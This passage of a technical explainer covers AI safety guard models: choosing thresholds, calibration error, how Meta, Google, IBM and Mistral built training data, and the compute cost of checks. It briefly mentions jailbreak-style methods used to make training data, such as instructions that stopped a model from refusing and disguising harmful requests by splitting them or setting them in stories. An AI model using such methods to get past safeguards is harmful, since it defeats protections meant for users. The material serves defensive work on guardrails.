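| 0.1 to 0.5 | 12 | 90 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 8 | 765 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the guard misses 20 harmful texts and raises 45 false alarms. The developer can change the threshold without changing the model's output. At 0.1, the guard misses only 8 harmful texts but raises 135 false alarms. At 0.9, it raises only 9 false alarms but misses 45 harmful texts.

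Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 12 more harmful texts and flags 90 more harmless ones, or 7.5 for each additional harmful one. This is worthwhile only if a missed harm does more than 7.5 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. If the risk score were the true probability of harm, a developer could set the threshold without a table like this one. The best threshold would be 1 / (1 + k), where k is the damage from a missed harm divided by the damage from a wrongful refusal. That gives 0.5 when the two are equally damaging and 0.1 when a missed harm does nine times as much damage.

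Padhi and colleagues' results show the trade-off. In their combined tests, Granite Guardian 3.0 8B caught 74% of the harmful texts with its default verdicts. It also flagged about 14% of the harmless ones, judging by its precision and the numbers of harmful and harmless texts. With a stricter threshold that limited false alarms to about 10%, it caught 68% of the harmful texts.

The same threshold can also have different effects on different kinds of text. Meta's card reports that Llama Guard 3 8B caught 93.1% of harmful English replies, with a false positive rate of 4.0%. In other languages it caught 80.5%, with a false positive rate of 3.3%. For replies that involved tools such as web search, it caught 88.4%, but the false positive rate was 17.6%. A developer might want a lower threshold for the other languages and a higher one for tool use.

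Developers have reason to doubt the usual default threshold of 0.5. Google warns that ShieldGemma may be "overly conservative", flagging too much, and recommends adjusting the threshold for each use. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, which tested guards on prompts and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The F1 of both ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, so at 0.5 they missed too many harmful texts.

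Part of that shift comes from using F1 as the metric. If scores are perfectly calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so a guard whose best F1 is 0.8 reaches it at a threshold of 0.4. An optimum near 0.1 is much lower than this effect explains, which suggests that both models gave very low scores to many harmful texts in this benchmark.

In IBM's comparison, the threshold appears to explain part of ShieldGemma 9B's low recall. The model's F1 was 0.404, against 0.758 for Granite Guardian 8B. The gap was much smaller on AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, at 0.753 against 0.871. A gap remained, so a better threshold alone would not have made the two models equal on those tests.

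### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

A guard is calibrated if its scores match how often the texts are harmful, so about 90% of texts scored near 0.9 should be harmful. The invented guard above is not calibrated, because only 25 (41%) of the 61 texts it scored between 0.5 and 0.9 were harmful. A developer who used the 1 / (1 + k) rule with these scores would block more harmless texts than intended.

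Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guards, including the first three generations of Llama Guard but not ShieldGemma or Granite Guardian. They used the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sorted each guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability of whichever label the guard chose. In each bin they compared the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were correct, and they averaged the gaps with more weight on fuller bins:

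ECE = sum over bins of (texts in bin / all texts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a guard is 95% confident about 100 texts and right about 80 of them, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 15 percentage points. Llama Guard 3's average gap was 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on replies. No guard in the study averaged below 11%, and the authors treat anything above 10% as poor. Llama Guard 3 gave most of its verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, so it was usually highly confident even when it was wrong.

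A guard model can classify accurately and still be poorly calibrated. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard, a guard from another research group, had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

Differences between policies probably inflate these figures, because the tests came from several groups with their own definitions of harm, while each guard learned a particular taxonomy. If Llama Guard confidently passes a text that its own policy allows but that is labelled harmful in the test, that counts as an overconfident mistake. Llama Guard 3's error ranged from 7.6% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests, to 33.4% on a test from NVIDIA's Aegis project. Developers face the same problem whatever the cause, because their product's policy will also differ from the guard's.

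The usual correction is temperature scaling. The developer collects labelled texts from the product, tries different values of T, and keeps the one whose scores best match the observed rates. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, which is close to the 80% accuracy of the guard that scored its verdicts at 95%. This needs no extra forward passes, but it doesn't make the guard any better at separating harmful texts from harmless ones.

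A developer without labelled texts can use contextual calibration, which means running the guard on an input with no content, seeing which verdict it scores higher, and correcting every later score for that bias. Liu and colleagues found that this worked better than temperature scaling for prompts but worse for replies.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Granite Guardian 3.0 produces a single output token, "Yes" or "No", according to Ollama's *granite3 guardian* page. Later versions add an optional reasoning mode, in which the template instructs the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and then its verdict between a second pair, which IBM labels "score". The verdict is still "yes" or "no" rather than a number.

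IBM's documentation for version 3.3 shows the model's reasoning for the Andy Warhol film example. The model copies the relevant sentences from the passage, compares their dates with the one in the reply, identifies "on December 24, 1922" as unsupported, and ends with the verdict "yes". A reviewer could find the error much faster with this text than with a bare verdict. However, IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* model card warns that the reasoning may contain unsafe content and "may not be faithful", meaning it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

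In IBM's safety tests, turning on reasoning lowered the F1 for detecting harm by 0.01 for Granite Guardian 4.1 and by 0.02 for version 3.3. Reasoning helped slightly when the models checked whether documents supported a reply. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.760 to 0.764 in version 4.1, and the largest gain on a single test was in version 3.3, from 0.720 to 0.773. Reasoning may help here because the model has to compare several statements in two texts. Each reasoning token takes another decoding pass, which adds delay.

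The new format also changes how an application extracts the verdict. Even with reasoning switched off, version 4.1 writes an empty pair of reasoning tags and the opening score tag before "yes" or "no", so the verdict is no longer the first output token. IBM's sample code searches the finished text for the score tags. The code limits the output to 2,048 tokens. If the reasoning ran past that limit, the output would contain no verdict, and the application would need a rule for whether to block the text.

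Custom criteria create another way to misread the verdict. "Yes" means that the text meets the criterion, so the text fails the check if the criterion describes a harm but passes if it describes a requirement, such as starting every line with a capital letter. *GraniteGuardian*, the documentation for another Mozilla.ai wrapper, advises developers to phrase every criterion as a violation because the software treats "yes" as a failed check.

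A developer who wants a numerical risk score can apply the sum over spellings to the first token after the opening score tag. IBM's sample code for version 3.3 requests the 20 most probable tokens at each step, which the calculation needs, but returns only the word. With reasoning switched on, the number would probably be of little use, because once the model has written that there is a risk and "the score is yes", the token after the tag is almost certain to be "yes", even in a borderline case.

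Results from another guard support this. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined GuardReasoner-VL, a 3B guard for text and images that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. About 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, so moving the threshold would change almost no verdicts. Na also found that regenerating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text. A developer who generated it several times and counted the verdicts to get a graded score would therefore use several times as much compute and still get nearly the same score for most texts.

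### A classification head instead of words

A developer can replace the layer that produces a guard's vocabulary logits with a classification head, a small layer with one output for each class, so the verdict doesn't have to be a word. In a model the size of Llama Guard 3-1B, the vocabulary layer contains about 262 million weights (128,000 × 2,048). A head with 14 outputs, one for each hazard, would contain fewer than 29,000.

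The head always returns a number, so the application doesn't have to add up spellings, search for tags or handle failed answers. It can also score all 14 hazards in a single pass, where Llama Guard would need 14 calls. But the head's weights start out untrained, whereas a model that answers in words has already learned something about "yes", "no" and "unsafe" in its earlier training. If the head has one output per hazard, adding a fifteenth hazard also means training it again, while a guard that answers in words needs only a change to its prompt.

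The classification head saves very little computation, because the model still has to run every token through its layers to produce the vector the head classifies. For a 210-token input, computing the vocabulary logits at the last position, which the head avoids, takes roughly 0.1% of the arithmetic in the whole pass.

Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, uses a head of this general kind on a 2B model for text and images. The head compares the last token's vector with two reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content, all learned in training. It combines the similarities within each group using a smoothed maximum, so a text can count as harmful by resembling only one of the harmful references. The difference between the two groups' results then goes through the same 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)) function that gives ShieldGemma its score. The scores were better calibrated than those in Liu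 and colleagues' study, though on different tests. ResponseGuard's calibration error was 4.3%, and fitting one temperature reduced it to 1.5%.

On replies, ResponseGuard had an average F1 of 77.3%, compared with 76.6% for GuardReasoner-VL, and was about 150 times faster. On prompts, it scored 75.9% against 78.7%, with most of the difference on tests that contained images. Both guards were trained on the same labelled examples but started from different base models. The comparison is good evidence that a guard can judge replies well without writing out its reasoning. It doesn't show whether a head is more accurate than the logits for "yes" and "no", because GuardReasoner-VL gives its verdict only after reasoning. Testing that would require two guards with the same base model and training data, one with a head and one that answers in a single word.

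## How the models are trained to judge

Meta, Google and IBM each turned an existing language model into a guard by supervised fine-tuning. They collected thousands of texts, labelled each one, and adjusted the model's weights until it reproduced those labels. What a guard classifies as harmful therefore depends largely on who chose and labelled its examples, and many of its errors come from those choices and labels.

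### How one example changes the model

Suppose the Linux question is a training example. The developer inserts it into the template to form the input, and the label, "safe", is the target. The model runs a forward pass and assigns "safe" a probability p, and the training software computes a loss of −ln(p). The loss is 0.51 if p is 0.60 and 0.02 if p is 0.98. If the label were "unsafe" and the model assigned that word a probability of 0.02, the loss would be 3.9. The software then calculates how each weight affected the loss and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

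Fedorov and colleagues explain that Llama Guard's loss covers only the tokens of the target, so the model isn't trained to predict the template or the user's message, which a guard never has to generate. When the text is harmful, the target also includes the category codes, so the model learns those from the same example. IBM puts the whole template in the user's turn of a chat and the label in the assistant's turn, the format its starting model already used.

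IBM and Google started from instruction-tuned models, which have already been trained to follow instructions, but Meta fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so instruction tuning isn't essential. Padhi and colleagues tried both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of IBM's Granite 3.0, and the instruction-tuned version made a better guard. They suggest that most instruction-tuned models have had safety training, so their internal states already separate desirable text from undesirable text. They didn't test this explanation, and practice at answering questions could also have helped.

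### Where the texts come from

All three families use HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that records which of an AI's replies people judged less harmful. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues kept only the opening prompt of each conversation and had a Llama model write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, which normally attacks models to find weaknesses, then labelled 13,997 prompt-reply pairs. The team assigned 3,915 prompts to criminal planning but only 166 to guns and illegal weapons and 89 to suicide and self-harm. A quarter of the data went to testing, which left roughly 67 self-harm prompts for training. Llama Guard 3 builds on this English data.

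Google generated most of ShieldGemma's training texts. Its Gemini model listed sensitive topics and kinds of writing, such as emails and tweets, and a language model wrote a prompt for each combination. For example, the topic "chef", the subtopic "stereotype", the format "report" and the harm "hate speech" produced a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Google made 50,000 prompts and 50,000 prompt-reply pairs this way. It then used one model to critique batches of these examples and another to write 20,000 harder or more varied ones based on the suggestions. Adding 14,000 examples from HH-RLHF brought the total to 134,000.

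The generated prompts targeted only four of the six harms Google trained ShieldGemma on. In the 4,500 examples Google set aside for testing, raters found 895 cases of hate speech but only 70 of violence and 40 of obscenity. The training examples came from the same pool, so they probably also include few cases of violence and obscenity, and ShieldGemma's verdicts on those two harms deserve less trust.

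Generated prompts may also lack the typing errors and slang of real messages, and may include context that real users leave out. According to *ShieldGemma*, the 9B model's best F1 was 0.828 on Google's own test prompts and 0.694 on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. Harmful texts are also rarer in ToxicChat, which accounts for part of the drop.

The three families share HH-RLHF as a source of training data, so they may also make the same mistakes, and running two of them together may protect a product less than their separate error rates suggest. Two of the public tests in IBM's comparison, AegisSafetyTest and BeaverTails, also take prompts from HH-RLHF, so they reveal little about how the guards handle other kinds of requests.

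### Choosing which texts people label

Paying three people to label each of 134,000 texts would be expensive, and most of the labels would teach the model little. Google used an algorithm called Cluster-Margin to pick 15,000. It first grouped the texts by similarity. An older Gemma model then estimated p, the probability that each text violated any of the policies, and the algorithm gave each text a margin:

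margin = |p − 0.5|

A text's margin is the distance between p and 0.5. The algorithm favours texts with small margins, such as 0.02 for p = 0.52, because the model is least certain about them. It mostly skips texts with p = 0.97 or p = 0.03, which both have a margin of 0.47. Google kept 10% of the high-margin texts in case the model had misclassified some of them. The algorithm then took texts from each group of similar texts in turn, so that near-copies of one request didn't fill the set. Google used 10,500 of the 15,000 selected texts for training, about as many as Meta had used for the first Llama Guard.

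IBM also looked for uncertain cases in its second round of labelling. The first round covered 7,000 pairs, each with an HH-RLHF prompt and a reply from one of three language models. Padhi and colleagues trained an early guard on these pairs, ran it on new ones, and sorted the results by the larger of its "Yes" and "No" scores. The lowest values are those nearest 0.5, so this is the same rule as Google's margin. They sent raters 1,000 pairs, 400 that the guard had flagged and 600 that it had passed. But the guard had flagged only 409 of about 11,000 replies, so the second round apparently included nearly every flagged reply, even those where the guard was confident.

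Selecting borderline texts makes each label more informative, but reasonable people disagree about how to label such texts. It also makes the share of harmful text far higher than in most products' traffic. About 40% of Google's test examples were harmful, which is another reason to recalibrate a guard's scores before relying on them.

### Whose judgement the guard learns

Google labelled each text by majority vote among three raters. If two raters consider a joke hateful and the third doesn't, the training target is "Yes", with no record of the disagreement.

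IBM also had three people label each pair through the company DataForce. Padhi and colleagues list 18 annotators, and most developers disclose less about theirs. All 18 lived in the United States, eight of them in Florida, and 15 had at least a bachelor's degree. They agreed least on jailbreaking, with scores of 0.725 on prompts and 0.670 on replies, where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored at least 0.81 on every other type of harm.

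The paper's examples help explain the difference. One prompt that it classes as jailbreaking asks, supposedly out of curiosity, what rules people commonly follow when they choose passwords, so a rater has to guess the motive. Its example of general harm asks how to figure out a phone's PIN, which someone locked out of their own phone might also ask. A guard trained on such labels will probably flag that person's question too.

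Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on both human and machine labels. To get enough harmful replies, its team wrote instructions that stopped a language model from refusing, then used Llama 3 to label the results. People and Llama 3 both helped to clean the data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that prompts were much harder to label than replies, for both people and models, and that human labels were slightly better, especially on borderline prompts. Llama Guard 3 may have learned some of Llama 3's mistakes from this process, so when it checks Llama 3's replies, it may miss the same harms that Llama 3 misses.

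Such mistakes can also pass from one version to the next. *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of safety in Arabic language models, reports that Meta trained Llama Guard 4 partly on data from two Llama Guard 3 models, so any wrong labels left after the cleaning may still affect the newer model.

### Harmless texts that look harmful

A guard could score well on simple training data by flagging words such as "kill" and "bomb". To discourage this, IBM had two Mixtral models write harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I smash a ball in tennis?" The models worked from ten categories, including words with two meanings, figurative language and historical events. IBM took the categories and sample prompts from XSTest, which it also used to test the finished guard, so Granite Guardian's XSTest results are weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar wording than they appear.

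IBM also had the Mixtral models disguise plain harmful requests as harmless ones, using 24 strategies such as splitting the request into pieces for the target model to reassemble or setting it in a historical story. To get varied replies to the harmless prompts, the team sometimes added a note telling the model either to comply or to refuse.

Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* card describes a similar effort to reduce false alarms. Meta collected harmless prompts, in several languages, that language models tend to refuse. For code-interpreter abuse, it focused on safe examples close to the boundary with unsafe ones. Even so, Llama Guard 3's false positive rate remained much higher for tools than for ordinary replies.

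Google tried to prevent a different shortcut, in which a guard treats the mention of a group as a sign of hate. It used a language model to make copies of training examples, replacing terms for gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation or religion with others of the same kind. A request for insults about Japanese tourists might become one about Brazilian tourists. People removed bad rewrites, and the remaining copies kept their original labels. This teaches the model to treat groups alike, but it assumes that a sentence is equally harmful whichever group it names, which isn't true of stereotypes with a particular history. Google warns that some verdicts may still change when the group changes.

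### Planting errors for the retrieval checks

IBM needed faulty answers for its checks on retrieval-augmented generation, so it took questions, passages and correct answers from two public reading-comprehension datasets and had a language model create the faults. In one example, a passage about the American folk singer Peggy Seeger says that she lived in Britain for more than 30 years, and the question asks for the nationality of her husband's wife.

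| Generated text | Fault | Check it trains |
|---|---|---|
| She is British | Contradicts the passage | Groundedness |
| She has lived in Britain for more than 30 years | True, but doesn't answer the question | Answer relevance |
| What is the name of her father? | The passage doesn't help to answer it | Context relevance |

The wrong answers are plausible because the model builds them from details in the passage, but they tend to contain one clear fault in a short sentence. A host's real mistakes may be harder to find, such as a single unsupported number in a long, otherwise accurate summary.

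### English-only training

Google generated prompts for ShieldGemma only in English, and IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian 3.0 on English data. Their starting models had some knowledge of other languages, so part of their ability to judge text carries over to those languages. *Shieldstral* reports that ShieldGemma 9B's F1 on prompts fell from 52.0% in English to 42.5% in Spanish and 32.3% in Arabic. Its F1 on replies was nearly the same in English (58.3%) and Arabic (57.5%).

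*SalamahBench* reports that Meta added conversations in other languages to the training data for Llama Guard 3, and both expert-written and translated examples for Llama Guard 4. Translation is a cheap way to cover more languages, but a translated dataset contains the insults and taboos of the original language and may omit local ones. Multilingual training data doesn't guarantee similar performance across languages. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.4% on English prompts but only 55.5% on Indonesian ones.

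### Learning to follow the policy in the prompt

A guard trained on one fixed policy could memorise it and ignore the policy section of the template. Inan and colleagues discouraged this by altering the category list during training. In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger and the reply suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning. If the training software removes that category from the template, it also changes the label to "safe". In other examples, it removes categories that the text doesn't violate. It also shuffles the category numbers so the model can't memorise them.

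Mistral assembled a much larger training set for Shieldstral in 2026, with about 54.1 million samples, of which 45.2 million came from public text datasets. Many samples reuse the same text with a different question, so the number of distinct texts is smaller.

The public datasets' labels conflict, since a rude reply may count as toxic in one and acceptable in another. Mistral wrote a separate conversion procedure for each dataset, which turned that dataset's labels into yes-or-no questions and added an instruction on how strict to be. The instructions were strict for data on jailbreaks and lenient for data on the quality of replies. The model can then learn from datasets that label similar texts differently, because the instruction accounts for the difference.

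Mistral also removed examples when an open language model labeled them differently. This removes many mislabeled examples, but also those where the human label was right and the model was wrong, which are some of the most useful for training a guard.

To teach fine distinctions between policies, Mistral had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each violated one policy but not a closely related one. One rewritten text urges someone to set a building on fire while the people inside are asleep. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about the related policy. Both samples contain the same text, so the model being trained must use the question to answer both correctly. This method produced 4.4 million samples.

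Mistral trained one version of the model on public data alone and another on public and generated data. It then merged the weights of both versions with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned model, in proportions of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The table shows results on a validation set of closely related policies.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
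| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% | 77.6% |
| Merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 86.1% |

The F1 scores make the generated data look more effective than it was. About 62% of the texts in this set violated the policy in question, so a guard that answered "yes" every time would have an F1 of 77%. The version with generated data found nearly all the violations but wrongly flagged about half of the other texts. Merging reduced that share to roughly one in eight, so much of the final model's ability to tell similar policies apart came from merging.

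The same language models wrote both the training texts and this validation set, which probably raised the scores. Shieldstral also did well on the final test, which Mistral wrote using different models, so its skill seems to extend beyond the style of its training texts.

ShieldGemma's results on that test suggest that a guard can learn some of these distinctions from far less data. The 9B model, trained on 10,500 examples, had an F1 of 95.5% on kidnapping, compared with 83.0% for Shieldstral. But on erotic content it scored 39.2%, compared with 94.2% for Shieldstral.

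Even after this training, a guard may not follow every policy as written. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, found in its own tests that Shieldstral did better with detailed, explicit policies than with terse ones. How closely any such guard follows the supplied policy, rather than the ideas of safety it has already learned, is still an open question according to ROOST.

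## Why the cost of a check grows with model size

The number of weights in a guard model largely determines how much arithmetic a check takes. Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian 3.0 are dense models, which means they use every weight to process every token. An 8-billion-parameter guard therefore does about eight times as much arithmetic as a 1-billion-parameter guard on the same text. An obviously harmless question takes as much arithmetic as a difficult one of the same length. How long users wait and what the developer pays also depend on the hardware and on how the application arranges its checks.

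### Two operations per weight

Nearly all of a language model's weights are in matrices. To pass a token's vector through a matrix, the computer multiplies each weight by one number from the vector and adds the product to a running total, so each weight takes two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token. In Llama Guard 3-1B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights and takes about 8.4 million FLOPs per token.

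*Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) counts the operations in models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. If H is the length of each vector, one layer works out as follows:

| Step in the layer | Weights | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the query, key and value vectors for attention | 3H² | 6H² |
| Combining the results of attention | H² | 2H² |
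| Transforming the vector after attention | 8H² | 16H² |
| Whole layer | 12H² | 24H² |

Llama and Gemma models use matrices of other shapes, but they still use two FLOPs per weight, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token. For a 1,000-token input, an 8B guard needs about 2 × 8 billion × 1,000, or 16 trillion, FLOPs.

Attention adds some work that involves no weights, because it compares each token with the tokens before it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formula, where the width is H:

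FLOPs per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × input length × width

The second term comes from comparing each token with every earlier token, which takes about 2H FLOPs per pair, and adding the earlier token's value vector, which takes about another 2H. In an input of T tokens, the average token has about T/2 tokens before it, so each layer needs about 4H × T/2, or 2HT, FLOPs per token.

Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With 1,000 tokens of input, attention adds 0.26 billion FLOPs to the 16 billion that each token needs for the weights, an increase of less than 2%. With 10,000 tokens it adds 16%, and at about 61,000 tokens it doubles the computation. Most chat messages are far shorter, so the 2N rule is accurate enough for them, but it underestimates the computation for long documents and agent histories.

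Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding table out of N because looking up a token's starting vector takes no arithmetic. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a third term, 2 × vocabulary × width, for computing the logits, and says that ignoring it skews estimates for small models. For Llama Guard 3-1B, one set of logits takes about 0.5 billion FLOPs, a quarter of the 2N estimate for a whole token. In a 1,000-token check, the extra computation is negligible if the software computes logits only at the last position.

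### What a 1,000-token check costs

The table applies the 2N rule to the rounded sizes in the models' names. It assumes two bytes per parameter, the usual format for an uncompressed model. The times assume 400 trillion FLOPs per second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum of the H100, a common NVIDIA data-centre GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models).

| Size | Example | FLOPs | Memory for weights | Time |
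|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Llama Guard 3-1B | 2 trillion | 2 GB | 5 ms |
| 2B | ShieldGemma 2B | 4 trillion | 4 GB | 10 ms |
| 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | 16 trillion | 16 GB | 40 ms |
| 9B | ShieldGemma 9B | 18 trillion | 18 GB | 45 ms |
| 27B | ShieldGemma 27B | 54 trillion | 54 GB | 135 ms |
| 70B | A large dense host | 140 trillion | 140 GB | 350 ms |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for several 8B guards but only one copy of ShieldGemma 27B. The 70B host needs at least two H100s. The 350 ms in the 70B host's row is total GPU time. Splitting the work across GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't reduce that total.

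An 8B guard that processes the same 1,000 tokens as a 70B host adds 11% to the arithmetic, and a 27B guard adds 39%. These proportions rise over a complete exchange because the guard processes more tokens than the host. If a user sends 1,000 tokens and the host replies with 200, the host needs about 168 trillion FLOPs. Llama Guard 3 8B, with only category names in its template, processes 1,200 tokens in the input check and 1,400 in the output check, which takes about 42 trillion FLOPs, or a quarter of the host's total. ShieldGemma 27B with four principles processes about 10,000 tokens across eight calls and needs 540 trillion FLOPs, more than three times the host's total.

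Any guard adds proportionally more arithmetic when the host is smaller. If the host in this example had 8 billion parameters, the two Llama Guard checks would take more than twice as much arithmetic as the host itself.

The same can happen with a large host if it is a mixture-of-experts model, because the 2N rule then applies only to active parameters, the ones used for a given token. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, but only about 17 billion are active. Llama Guard 4, a cut-down version of Scout, uses all 12 billion of its parameters, so it does about 70% as much arithmetic per token as Scout.

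### Why output tokens take longer than input tokens

A GPU must load a weight from memory before it can do arithmetic on it. An H100 can load about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so loading the 16 GB of weights in an 8B guard takes about 4.8 ms. In prefill, the GPU uses each weight it loads for all the input tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes 40 ms. Loading happens at the same time, so the arithmetic determines how long the pass takes.

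In decoding, the GPU has to load the same 16 GB for each extra output token from an 8B guard. This takes about 4.8 ms, as long as processing 120 input tokens. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.04 ms, so the GPU's arithmetic units are idle about 99% of the time. Each extra output token takes about 0.6 ms with a 1B guard and about 16 ms with a 27B guard.

Under these assumptions, loading and arithmetic take equally long at about 120 input tokens, whatever the size of the model. Both times rise in proportion to N, so N cancels out:

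tokens at break-even = 400 trillion FLOPs per second / 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 120

(Each weight takes two FLOPs per token and occupies two bytes, so the twos also cancel.) Granite Guardian's prompt for the Linux question is about 120 tokens long, right at this point. Trimming such a prompt further would save arithmetic but hardly any time. Llama Guard's full category descriptions do add time. With them, the prompt for the same question is 810 tokens long and takes an 8B guard about 32 ms, compared with 8 ms for the 210-token version with only the category names.

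A guard's output format can affect the time a check takes more than the length of its policy does. Llama Guard produces its verdict directly from prefill, but if a text is unsafe, it needs perhaps four more passes, or about 19 ms, to write the line break and category code. Granite Guardian 4.1 writes tags before its verdict. If these come to ten tokens, they take about 48 ms, which is longer than an 8B model needs to process 1,000 tokens of input.

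Servers reduce this waste by batching, or processing several texts at the same time. If 50 checks each need another output token, the GPU can load the weights once and use them for all 50. The step still takes about 5 ms, or 0.1 ms per check. Batching helps much less with prefill, because 1,000 tokens already keep the arithmetic units busy. Fifty such checks need 50 times the arithmetic of one, so they take about two seconds.

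A guard's share of GPU time is smaller than its share of FLOPs because prefill uses the GPU more efficiently than decoding. In the exchange above, the two Llama Guard checks take a quarter as much arithmetic as the 70B host, nearly all of it in prefill. If the host wrote its 200-token reply for one user at a time, it would spend over eight seconds of GPU time just loading weights, while the two checks would take about 0.1 seconds. If the host served 50 users at once, its GPU time per exchange would fall to about half a second, and the checks would add about 20% to that.

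### What multiplies the work

Product decisions can raise the cost of checking as much as a larger model can. Each extra policy or separate output check adds another pass over the text, and streaming and long conversations can add many more.

Streaming, in which a product displays words as the host writes them, can require many checks of one reply. Suppose the template and the user's prompt take 300 tokens, and the host writes a reply of 500. A single check at the end covers 800 tokens. If the application checks the reply so far after every 50 tokens, it makes ten calls, of 350, 400 and so on up to 800 tokens:

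| Interval between checks | Calls | Tokens processed | FLOPs for an 8B guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of reply only | 1 | 800 | 13 trillion |
| 100 tokens | 5 | 3,000 | 48 trillion |
| 50 tokens | 10 | 5,750 | 92 trillion |
| 10 tokens | 50 | 27,750 | 444 trillion |

At the shortest interval, an 8B guard does more arithmetic than a 27B guard would in ten 800-token checks. The developer could check only the newest words, but a harmful instruction split across two checks might then pass both.

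A growing conversation has the same effect. If each of ten turns adds 500 tokens and the application sends the full history every time, the guard processes 500 tokens at the first turn, 1,000 at the second and 5,000 at the tenth. The total is 27,500 tokens for a conversation of 5,000. An 8B guard therefore uses 440 trillion FLOPs instead of 80 trillion, not counting the template. The total grows with the square of the number of turns, so at 50 turns the guard would process about 640,000 tokens for a conversation of 25,000. A cache can avoid most of this repetition, as the section on cheaper guards explains.

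Agents make more calls than chatbots because they exchange messages with tools and other models. NVIDIA (2026) describes a system that checks every user message, every request to an outside model and its response, and every tool call and its result. NVIDIA estimates that one session could need tens or hundreds of these decisions. If a session had 100 checks of 8,000 tokens each, an 8B guard would need about 13 quadrillion FLOPs for the weights alone, as many as for 800 ordinary checks of 1,000 tokens. At this length, attention would add another 13%.

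These factors multiply. Checking a streamed reply ten times, each time against four separate policies, takes 40 forward passes. Moving to this arrangement from a single final check against one policy may therefore increase compute more than replacing a 1B guard with a 27B one.

### How the arithmetic compares with measured times

The measured speeds of small guards don't follow the 2N rule closely. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, compared the speed of their small guard, LEG, with that of other guards. They timed some models themselves, one text at a time, and took the other times from earlier papers. All the figures are for H100 GPUs.

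| Guard | Parameters | Time per text | Who timed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG xs | 22M | 7.8 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
| LEG base | 86M | 8.3 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 86M | 9.5 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
| LEG large | 304M | 14.6 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
| DuoGuard | 500M | 16.5 ms | DuoGuard paper |
| ToxicChat-T5 Large | 770M | 32.0 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 58.9 ms | DuoGuard paper |
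| ShieldGemma | 2B | 57.9 ms | DuoGuard paper |
| GuardReasoner | 1B to 8B | 26.7 to 35.8 ms | GuardReasoner paper |

The Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma times are for the smallest models in those families, not the 8B and 9B models that most comparisons use. The 2N rule gives 5 ms and 10 ms for these two models, even with 1,000 tokens of input. The measured times are about 12 and 6 times as long, and ShieldGemma was slightly faster despite having twice as many parameters.

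Fixed delays probably explain much of the gap. A GPU runs a model as a long sequence of small operations, each of which takes time to start, and no layer can begin until the previous one has finished. The LEG results fit this explanation. The xs and base versions both have 12 layers, and their times differ by only 6% even though base has four times as many parameters. The large version has 24 layers and takes nearly twice as long as base. Any output tokens after the verdict would add more of these delays.

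For small models with short inputs, the number of layers and the number of output tokens can affect the delay more than the parameter count does. The parameter count still matters on a busy server, because a smaller model needs less arithmetic per text, so the GPU can process more texts together.

GuardReasoner's times are too short to be the delay for a single check. It writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and an 8B model on an H100 needs about 4.8 ms per output token, so 35.8 ms allows only about seven tokens. The figure is almost certainly the total time for a large batch divided by the number of texts. The memory figure supports this. Islam and Surdeanu list 78 GB for GuardReasoner, while the weights of its 8B version occupy 16 GB, and serving software for large batches commonly reserves the rest of the GPU's memory for KV caches.

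*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports 4,408 ms per query for GuardReasoner-8B, over 120 times as long. Islam and Surdeanu considered their comparison fair because all the times came from the same type of GPU, but this example suggests that using the same GPU model is not enough to make times comparable. GuardReasoner could rank ahead of Llama Guard 3-1B or far behind it, depending on which paper's figure is used.

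Batch size can change the relative speed of two guards, even on the same machine. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) compares LR-Guard, which reasons in internal vectors, with its teacher model, ARBITER, which writes out its reasoning in words. Both ran on an H100.

| Output from LR-Guard | Speedup with one text at a time | Speedup with batches of 50 |
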